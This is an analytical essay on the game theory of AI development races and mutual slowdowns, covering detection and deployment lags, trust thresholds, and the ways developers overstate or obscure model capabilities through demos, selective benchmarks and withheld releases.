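Economists call this a logistic contest function. The number *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows the race approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version. Suppose two states are evenly matched and one lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 52 percent if *m* is 1, to 65 percent if *m* is 6, and to 88 percent if *m* is 20. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses the same function but divides by "technological uncertainty" where Emery-Xu and colleagues multiply by decisiveness.

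Luck makes the biggest difference when the two states know they are level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, they would take no precautions. With the logistic function, the equilibrium safety for an exact tie is 2/(*me*), capped at 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), level rivals choose complete safety if *m* is 2 or less, 0.5 if *m* is 4, and 0.1 if *m* is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk usually rises with decisiveness. In their model, having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, and public information is safer than private unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer than public at *m* = 6, a fairly decisive race in which a score advantage of 0.5 wins about 95 percent of the time. The threshold would be different with other values.

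When states know each other's capabilities, the danger is concentrated in close races, where adding a little luck to the outcome removes much of the reason to cut corners on safety. If each state knows only its own capability, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks because they expect to be behind. The typical gap between winner and loser is also wider, so a little luck hardly changes anyone's chances, and safety recovers more slowly as the role of luck grows.

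Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If each state runs risky tests during the race, the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, and the overall risk goes up. This seems closer to the situation in AI, where several companies release powerful models within months of each other. It also makes bluffing less attractive to a leader, because a laggard that keeps racing can do harm even if it never wins.

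People may also exaggerate how decisive a race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness and link it to a greater willingness to take risks. Their example is the test of the first bomb, which went ahead although Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The Americans had other reasons to hurry by then, including the war.

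People who describe AI progress as rapid and certain can have a similar effect, even if they say nothing about any particular rival. Suppose two level states with full enmity are in a race where *m* is 2, but both believe it is 8. By the formula for a tie, each lowers its safety from 1 to 0.25. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress may add needless risk. Their example, from 2023, was media excitement about language models and the imminent arrival of transformative AI. They contrasted this with experts who at the time thought transformative AI was decades away.

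### How well the models fit the evidence

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases.

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | ICBM race: high risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race fits the model best. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority but hurried after Sputnik. A launch failed in December 1957, and another succeeded the next month. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. That also fits the model, though a single secret programme is weak evidence.

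The ICBM case is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States took a risky path because it believed it was behind, and might not have done so if the Soviets had credibly revealed what they had. But Eisenhower did not adopt the Gaither programme, and much of the American expansion came after intelligence agencies had found that the United States was ahead. The case is also about how many missiles a country builds, whereas the model is about how carefully it builds them. Countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew they were far behind, but they also gained access to civilian nuclear technology and risked punishment if they built weapons.

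In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues write that leading AI laboratories regularly published results that showed roughly how capable they were, yet still invested heavily in safety research. Armstrong and colleagues' model would not lead one to expect this. Luck would explain it, but so would a fear of lawsuits or a desire to attract researchers who care about safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

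A laboratory experiment supports one part of both models, that contenders take more risks when they are behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed data from 338 people who played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved players 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned them more right away, but it raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

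The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. They found no difference, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. When they explored the data further, they found that players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. Players who were ahead were more careful.

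The result about the opponent's last move was robust. The result about position was less robust. When both players had just chosen safely, being further ahead was linked to greater care, but the link was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. In the experiment, a setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a disaster in the models hits everyone. The experiment did not test false claims, but if people cut corners when they are behind, they will probably also do so when a rival's boast makes them think they are behind.

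### What one-shot models leave out

In both models, a team's capability is fixed before the race begins, so a frightening claim about one team can only make the other teams less careful. But during the missile gap, people who believed the Soviet Union was ahead mostly wanted to build more weapons.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. If each firm has more resources, AGI arrives sooner. The extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but make it more dangerous when there are many. So an alarming claim that brings a company's rivals more investment would not necessarily increase the danger if there are few firms.

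Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from committing to go slower. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, its competitors should then slow down too, if the commitment is convincing. A firm may therefore do more for safety by making its intentions believable than by revealing its capability.

Both models also let each contender choose its level of safety only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) criticize Armstrong and colleagues for this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, firms can change speed at any time, and hidden progress makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain.

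The model also leaves out deliberate lying. Contenders either know a rival's true capability or know nothing about it, and no one chooses what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for later work.

Finally, teams in these models cannot partly believe a claim. The leader in the earlier example has a true lead of 0.6 and faces a laggard whose boast, if true, would cut that lead to 0.2. If the leader takes the boast seriously and chooses a safety of 0.2, it wins whether or not the boast is true. If it ignores the boast and chooses 0.6, it wins only if the boast is false; otherwise the laggard overtakes it, and at full enmity it gets nothing. The leader therefore does better to keep its safety at 0.6 as long as it thinks the boast is less than two-thirds likely to be true. Above that threshold, it drops straight to 0.2. A leader that is already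 60 percent convinced could give up most of its precautions after one more persuasive demonstration.

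## What hidden progress does to a mutual slowdown

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why two firms that would both rather stop might carry on. The one-shot models can't answer that, because their contenders choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep developing AI and watching each other, and the outcome depends heavily on how soon each can tell that the other has stopped.

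### Stopping when each firm can see the other

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on the leading firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

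In the simplest version, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a constant rate α. Suppose its rival has already stopped. Carrying on is worthwhile as long as α is greater than the hazard λ. If the hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, it catches up with α at the time

τ = (1/κ) ln(α/λ₀).

With α = 0.5, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, and time in years, that is after 2.3 years.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond this threshold. A firm at the threshold would stop if its rival already had, because further progress would add more danger than profit. The rival knows this, so it can stop first and count on the other firm to follow, even without a treaty.

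Perfect observation keeps two rivals from racing to disaster, but they still stop later than they would have agreed to. Each firm's progress also lowers its rival's profit, at a rate β, and neither takes that loss into account. If they could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop when the hazard reaches α − β. With β = 0.25, that comes after about seven months instead of 2.3 years.

### When news of a stop arrives late

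Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped developing. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average delay, or detection lag, is 1/ω. During the lag, the firm that stopped keeps its old technology while its rival moves ahead and takes some of its profit. The danger also continues because the rival is still developing.

One of their numerical examples shows how much this matters. If we treat its rates as yearly, firms discount future profits at 10 percent, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the hazard is constant at 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. The hazard is above α from the start, so both firms would do best to stop immediately. If they do, each gets the equivalent of ten years' current profit, compared with 1.18 years' worth if both race forever. A firm that stops without its rival ever noticing gets only 0.74 years'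 worth.

Stopping first is therefore a gamble on how quickly the news gets through. It beats racing forever if

ω > *r*α/(λ − α + β),

where *r* is the discount rate. In the example this means an average lag of less than 15 years. With a longer lag, racing forever is an equilibrium, although both firms know that it ends in disaster. Equilibria in which they stop exist as well, so a long lag makes ruin possible without making it certain.

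An AI company's shutdown of its development could not plausibly go unnoticed for anywhere near fifteen years. At least with these numbers, two firms that trusted each other to act sensibly would have little to fear from slow news. A shorter lag still causes some delay, because each firm would rather stop second. If the average lag is a month, the firm that stops second gains about half a year's profit over the one that stops first. But each month that both continue costs each of them about 0.6 years' profit, so it makes no sense to hold out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news is fast enough, and under some conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot beyond the threshold is at most of order 1/ω, which means it shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

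### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

Uncertainty about whether a rival is willing to stop harms a mutual slowdown more than delayed news of its progress does. Suppose each firm is either rational or what game theorists call "crazy", meaning that it will never stop whatever happens, and neither knows which kind the other is. A firm that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way as a crazy one.

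Two rational firms can now stop in either of two ways. They can stop together on a date that both expect, but each is then tempted to keep developing past that date until it has proof that the other has stopped. The faster that news would arrive, the less a firm loses by waiting for it. Quick detection therefore encourages both firms to keep developing, so neither gives the other the proof it is waiting for. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that its rival is rational and will follow. Quick detection helps in this case, because a rational rival follows sooner.

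The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational.

| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What happens at 8.3 percent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
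| 3 months | 29% | 6% | Stopping first can pay, and two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 56% |

These rows illustrate the three zones of trust. With low trust, nobody ever stops. With medium trust, rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise be likely to keep racing. Also at high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

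At 8.3 percent trust, cutting the detection lag from three years to one removes the only way the firms had to stop. Another way becomes available only when the lag is below about seven months. If trust is below about 5 percent, no speed of detection helps.

In the example, firms sometimes stop even when they think their rival is probably crazy, because the technology is so dangerous that racing is nearly worthless. Firms that think the technology is less dangerous need to trust each other more. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, firms facing a one-year lag need 58 percent trust to stop together and 25 percent to stop first.

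### Slowing down without stopping

Real developers can slow down and speed up again, and their existing systems do not become harmless when research halts. Fudenberg and Koh had noticed the second problem in *Racing to Ruin*. If a background danger persists after development stops, firms compare their profits with how fast the danger is growing, not with how large it is. A severe but steady danger therefore won't stop the race. Raising the danger at every stage of development makes the race longer, because the firms have less of a future to protect.

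Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, deals with both points. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face risk, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Racing means going at full speed. When the firms are level, pacing means that both advance at speed *g*.

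Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, which are easiest to follow if the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ:

- If λ is less than (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium, because both firms earn more by racing, risk included, than by pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing no longer is, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

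If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the growing one does.

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example from the paper, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the beginning. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but enough to make the leader race.

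Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. With α = 1, β = 0.8 and *g* = 0.5 (all rates per year), the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.5. Raising *g* to 0.9 lowers them to 0.02 and 0.1. In this model, safety research reduces the risk directly and also leaves firms with less to gain by running ahead of that research.

### The deployment lag

All of this assumes that each firm can always see the other's capability. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time *L* before its release, and that it earns no profit and causes no danger until then. Two firms can try to pace by following a rule: each keeps to the agreed speed as long as its rival seems to, and races forever after any departure. A firm that breaks the rule goes undetected for time *L* and builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which the rival can never make up if both race.

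Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) to each firm, measured in years of its initial profit. For a constant hazard, breaking the rule is worth

*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(*r* − α + β*g* + λ)*s*) d*s* + e^(β(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫ from *L* to ∞ of e^(−(*r* − α + β + λ)*s*) d*s*.

The first term is the cheat's profit while its rival is still pacing, and the second is its profit after the rival has joined the race. *B* rises with *L*. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing if and only if *B*(*L*) is no greater than the value of pacing, so they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag.

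With the values above and a discount rate of 30 percent a year, the condition gives the following limits. The values are illustrative and not estimates for real companies.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | none |
| 0.12 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 7 months |
| 0.20 | 14 months |
| 0.30 | 30 months |
| 0.50 or more | any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. If the danger is great enough, a firm doesn't want to move faster than is safe, even when nobody can see its progress.

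In this version of the model, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag does not guarantee pacing. If the firms expect each other to race, they will both race, however much of each other's progress they can see. Revealing internal progress early makes a slowdown possible, but each firm must still expect the other to slow down.

### How far internal models run ahead of released ones

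Fudenberg and Koh introduced the lag because AI companies' internal systems differ from the ones the public can use. Their source for this difference is a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the risks of misaligned AI agents inside companies. They do not quantify the lag.

Some recent models give an idea of how long developers can have a model before they release it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023. A later revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists three 2026 models that their developers also appear to have used internally before release: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, Anthropic began using a first version internally on 24 February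 and had still not released it to the public four months later.

But rivals could learn about Mythos well before the four months were up. In its *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many benchmarks. The detection lag, the time until rivals knew, was about six weeks, much shorter than the deployment lag. Fudenberg and Koh's model does not distinguish the two lags, because it assumes rivals learn about a system only when it is released. The detection lag, not the deployment lag, threatens pacing, and a developer can shorten it without releasing the system.

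A developer can choose not to release a system. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that external release produces user reports, outside research and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. Internal systems may also change continuously instead of in numbered versions, so there may be no single date from which to measure a lag.

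The gap between companies' internal and public models may widen. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One thought companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Participants also named forces that work against secrecy, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Boasting reveals that a system exists, even when it misleads rivals about how strong the system is.

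Developers also use hidden models to build the next ones, whereas the theory assumes that a hidden model sits idle until release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that staff who used Mythos were on average four times as productive. If productivity on that scale speeds up research even modestly, a firm that breaks the rule gains more than (1 − *g*)*L*, and the longest tolerable lags are shorter than in the table. Internal use can also cause accidents, which would make cheating less attractive, but the research gain seems to be the stronger effect for a firm that already thinks its internal safeguards are good.

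Some safety measures widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions Anthropic's caution with Mythos and the American government's restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, and argues against delaying a release unless development and internal use slow down too. Its author concedes that early release helps rivals, who can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs. A developer that publishes test results without releasing the model avoids most of this problem.

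Disclosure can also alarm rivals. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, its competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI research. They suggest giving such details to regulators or other trusted third parties in confidence, and publishing some other information after a short delay. That protects the developer, but it does little to sustain a mutual slowdown unless someone tells rivals in time whether the developer has kept to the agreed speed. Fudenberg and Koh's rule also calls for a rival to race when it learns of a departure. The prospect of that response keeps firms from cheating, but only if they expect to be found out.

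### What the results take for granted

The results about lags and trust are for two firms. If firms can observe each other perfectly, the argument about stopping extends to any number of them, because the last firm left would stop, so the one before it can stop too, and so on back to the first. Trust doesn't extend so easily. If a developer has five rivals and thinks each is 90 percent likely to stop when the others do, the chance that all five will stop is only 59 percent, assuming their decisions are independent.

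Both papers also assume that the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is, and that each knows the other agrees. Suppose in the pacing example one firm puts the hazard at 0.2 and the other at 0.08. The second firm would prefer to race no matter what its rival did, even if it could see everything. Better monitoring would only show the first firm sooner that it was alone in slowing down. AI developers disagree about the danger at least this much, so this assumption may be the hardest to satisfy.

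Finally, both papers assume that whatever a firm observes about its rival is true, so neither allows for exaggeration. In *Racing to Ruin*, a signal that the rival has stopped is conclusive. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a release shows exactly what its developer could do at the time. Under the pacing rule, a firm that kept to the agreed speed but overstated its progress to impress investors would appear to be cheating, and its rival would respond by racing forever. A sensible rival would check the claim before responding, but it would need a way to do so.

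A false claim of having stopped works differently. Suppose one firm in the first example falsely announces a halt, and its rival believes it and stops. If the first firm never stops, the rival's payoff falls from 1.18 years' profit to 0.74. A firm that meant to race forever would tell this lie because its profits are higher when its rival has stopped. A rational firm that wanted its rival to stop first would tell it too. Any firm can make the announcement without giving anything up, so it is cheap talk and reveals little about which kind of firm made it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic holds that a meaningful pause would require "that each can verify that the others have actually stopped."

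The longer a firm would need to confirm such an announcement, the less sure it has to be that the announcement is true before stopping. Fudenberg and Koh's formula for stopping together also applies to this choice, with the probability that the announcement is true in place of trust. If confirmation takes three years on average, the firm does better to stop without waiting for it as long as the announcement is at least 7.5 percent likely to be true. That threshold rises to 29 percent if confirmation takes three months, and to 52 percent if it takes one month. A firm that can check quickly loses little by carrying on until it has proof. When checking is slow and the danger is great, a firm may have to stop even if it thinks the claim is probably false.

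## How AI capability claims are produced and where they mislead

The credibility of a claim depends partly on what its maker gains if others believe it. AI developers address investors, customers, recruits, regulators and rivals, often in the same announcement. They have reasons to exaggerate their systems' capabilities to some of these audiences and understate them to others, which makes vague claims attractive.

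### Why developers overstate, understate and stay vague

Training a leading model is expensive, and investors fund it because they expect better models to follow. Researchers and customers tend to choose the laboratory that seems to be ahead. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter describes companies competing to sell AI to the American military. Some have marketed language models as ready to replace the analysts who combine intelligence reports, without accounting for the models' tendency to invent facts or the military's shortage of clean data.

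A company can also gain by overstating someone else's AI. According to Transformer, the American technology industry has used the story of a race with China to argue for policies as different as military partnerships and lighter regulation.

Developers also have reasons to understate what their models can do, though these get less attention. Laws and companies' own safety policies often impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed some level of capability, so describing a model modestly may help a developer avoid those duties. Strong capability claims can also hurt a developer in court. If someone uses its model to do harm, a victim can quote the company's announcement to show that it knew what the model could do.

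Some capabilities are worth more if nobody knows about them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders who learn enough about a hacking technique can block it, whereas a nuclear missile deters best when the enemy knows it exists. The paper adds that this is somewhat overstated, because defenders already assume that a skilled team can break into almost anything with enough time. A country that appears too far ahead may also frighten others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers the risk that foreign governments expecting the United States to gain a decisive advantage from AI will start a preventive war or develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

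A developer may want investors to think its model is strong and regulators to think it is weak. It could tell each group what suits it in private, but a public claim reaches both. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, a 1989 economics paper by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, shows that a second audience can make a speaker more honest. The developer has less reason to exaggerate to investors if regulators will hear the same claim. But it can also choose words that each audience will interpret differently.

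Nobody can show that a claim about "AGI" is wrong without first settling what the term means. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to the newsletter Latent Space. Two months later, the AI commentator Ethan Mollick called a competing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes a related complaint about military AI, that developers seldom specify exactly what a system is for, so nobody can say whether it works.

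Developers can make most capability claims with little risk, even if the claims are false. Releasing a model is more credible evidence of its capabilities, because users would expose a weak one within hours. Claims made before a release, or without one, need more scrutiny.

### Announcing a product early

In 1964 IBM announced a very fast computer to compete with the 6600, which a smaller company, Control Data, was already selling. Some customers decided to wait for IBM's, which did not arrive until 1967. Control Data sued, and the companies settled in 1973. In *Truth or Consequences* (2001), Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao later examined announcements of new software and concluded that some firms deliberately announced products far too early, to discourage competitors.

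Such an announcement can keep a rival out only if the rival thinks it is likely enough to be true. Suppose that only 30 percent of the firms that could announce a product really have one coming. Suppose also that a rival gains as much by competing with a firm that is bluffing as it loses by competing with one that isn't. The rival then stays out only if the announcement is at least 50 percent likely to be true. If firms can bluff without penalty, they all announce, only 30 percent of the announcements are true, and the rival ignores them all.

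Now suppose that missing a launch date does a bluffer reputational damage worth a fifth of what it would gain by keeping the rival out. In equilibrium, three in seven of the firms without a product announce one anyway. Half of all announcements are then true, and an announcement keeps the rival out a fifth of the time. If the penalty rose to half the gain, firms would bluff just as often, and the rival would stay out more often, because bluffing has to remain just worthwhile. Only a penalty as large as the gain would stop the bluffing. An announcement can therefore deter a sensible rival even if half of all announcements are false.

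AI developers also talk about models before anyone can use them. OpenAI spent weeks previewing Astra's results in mathematics, according to the newsletter *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*. Whatever its purpose, a preview like this gives customers a reason to put off paying for a competitor's model. Astra largely lived up to the preview. On release it scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to Latent Space. The first newsletter's reviewers still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for building complicated apps.

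### The duck video

On 6 December 2023, Google announced its Gemini models and published a six-minute video of one in use. In the video, a person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures, while Gemini seems to watch and comment aloud without delay.

The next day the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that no such conversation had taken place. Google confirmed that it had prompted the model with still frames from the footage and typed questions. In the video, a person silently makes three gestures, and Gemini identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. In the test Google described on its developer blog, the prompt included all three pictures together and the text "Hint: it's a game."

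Google said that the prompts and outputs in the video were real, and a note under it disclosed that the company had shortened the outputs and reduced the delay. But the video exaggerated what the model had done. Recognising a game from three selected pictures and a hint is much easier than following a live scene and deciding when to speak. Outsiders could not check, because Google did not release the largest Gemini model until the following February.

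In May 2024 OpenAI showed a model talking and responding to a camera live on stage. A day later Google published a similar demonstration, this time stating that it had filmed each part in a single take and in real time. A rival that took Google's December video literally would have credited the company with an ability it could not show for another five months. An error of that size is serious for a company planning its next launch but matters little to a government planning ten years ahead.

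### Cummings's argument about fake AI

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, warned in "The AI that Wasn't There" that faked AI could draw other countries into costly attempts to build something impossible. Her essay appeared in June 2020 as part of the *Policy Roundtable* introduced by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues.

Her first premise was that an audience often can't tell whether an impressive result comes from software or from hidden people, "Wizard of Oz" style. Companies had already done this on a small scale. People had posed as chatbots that scheduled meetings, and call-centre staff had typed out recordings that software was supposedly transcribing. In a later example, cited by Khlaaf and West, American prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app with fraud in April 2025, alleging that workers in the Philippines were making the purchases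 that its AI was meant to make.

Like James Lewis, she contrasted AI with older weapons that anyone could see and count, such as warships. She used driverless cars as an example of the possible waste. Inflated promises had set off a race to be first to market that had already cost more than $100 billion, and she wrote that no company had yet shown it could keep a car driving without a safety driver. She advised governments to learn to detect fake claims before paying to counter them, much as a missile defence has to tell warheads from decoy balloons.

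The argument is strongest for systems that outsiders cannot use, such as military software and unreleased models, and weaker for public chatbots, which competitors can test extensively. The contrast with physical weapons is also less sharp than she suggests, since observers in Moscow in 1955 mistook ten bombers for 28.

Cummings's judgement of which capabilities were out of reach has not held up well. In October 2020, four months after her essay appeared, Waymo opened a taxi service without safety drivers to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. Many companies lost their money on driverless cars, but the goal was achievable. She also doubted that AI could reason well under uncertainty, which was a fair description of the systems of 2020. A government that had applied her advice too strictly would have rejected early versions of some real capabilities along with the fake ones.

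### The best of 27 scores

Developers can choose which benchmark scores to publish and which version of a model to test, even though scores look more objective than videos. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and reported that it had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score came from an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which was different from the model people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but LMArena's operators said it should have made it clearer. When they tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

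Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. The site let developers do this and publish only the results they liked. LMArena disputed some of the paper's figures and replied that any developer could test models before release.

Testing many variants raises the best score even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good models, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. On LMArena's scale, a 20-point difference means winning 53 percent of comparisons instead of 50. That matters little to users, but it can move a model up several places near the top of the table. Further votes would bring the score down, but only after the launch.

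Contamination is a separate problem, in which a model has trained on the test questions or very similar material. Developers with many models on LMArena collect many of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues found that training on data from the site could more than double a model's win rate on a related test. The model had become better at the kind of question LMArena's users ask, but its general ability may not have changed.

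Even an accurate score can support too broad a claim. OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. The company reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at 75 minutes for an earlier model. This is real progress, but the model still missed over a quarter of the marks. Saying that it "can" do these tasks means that it sometimes succeeds, but anyone deciding whether to hand over customer records needs to know how often it fails. Readers can make a similar mistake with cost figures, such as the one DeepSeek published for a training run, if they take one part of the cost for the whole.

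Some benchmarks are poor measures to begin with. In reviews published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to decide on another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### A tie that hides a gap

Epoch also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This makes models easy to rank, but two models can reach the same score in different ways. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the scores down. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A bank that wanted to modernise its software should therefore have ranked the two models differently from a university that wanted to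 prove theorems. By late October, Epoch's score for Fable 5.1 had risen to 166, so a model's score can change within weeks by as much as the gap between two leading models.

Epoch tested models on real work by giving them tasks that its own staff perform, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In the first round, which covered 11 tasks and six models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent each (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

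In November Epoch tested their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two were roughly level on the index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee on any task. A rival that relied on the index would have missed both the gap between the two models and how far both fell short of a competent employee.

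Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from older ones, which gives little information about how either compares with a person. They also favour tasks that a computer can grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. Epoch's staff tasks require a model to find out what the job involves, choose its tools and deal with complications.

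The 17-point gap is a rough estimate. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 11 tasks has a standard error of 9 points, so a 17-point gap suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The tasks also all come from a single employer that does a particular kind of research.

A broader benchmark ranked the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they found it bad at software engineering. OpenAI and Anthropic could each truthfully cite a favorable result, OpenAI from this benchmark and Anthropic from Epoch's. Someone who saw only one of these results would think it was clear who was ahead.

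### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs. The company published a paper, some samples and a much smaller version, but held back the full model because people might use it to produce misleading news or spam. News outlets ran headlines calling it too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. That August two computer scientists from Brown University trained a model of the same size and put it online. In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

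Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it made a similar decision seven years later. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos but gave access only to a few dozen organisations, mostly ones that maintain or defend important software. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that defenders needed time to prepare before attackers got it.

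Other people saw commercial motives in the decision. Sam Altman called it fear-based marketing on a podcast that month. Some observers noted that a restricted release also stopped competitors from training their own models on Mythos's outputs. A company could have such motives and still be sincerely cautious.

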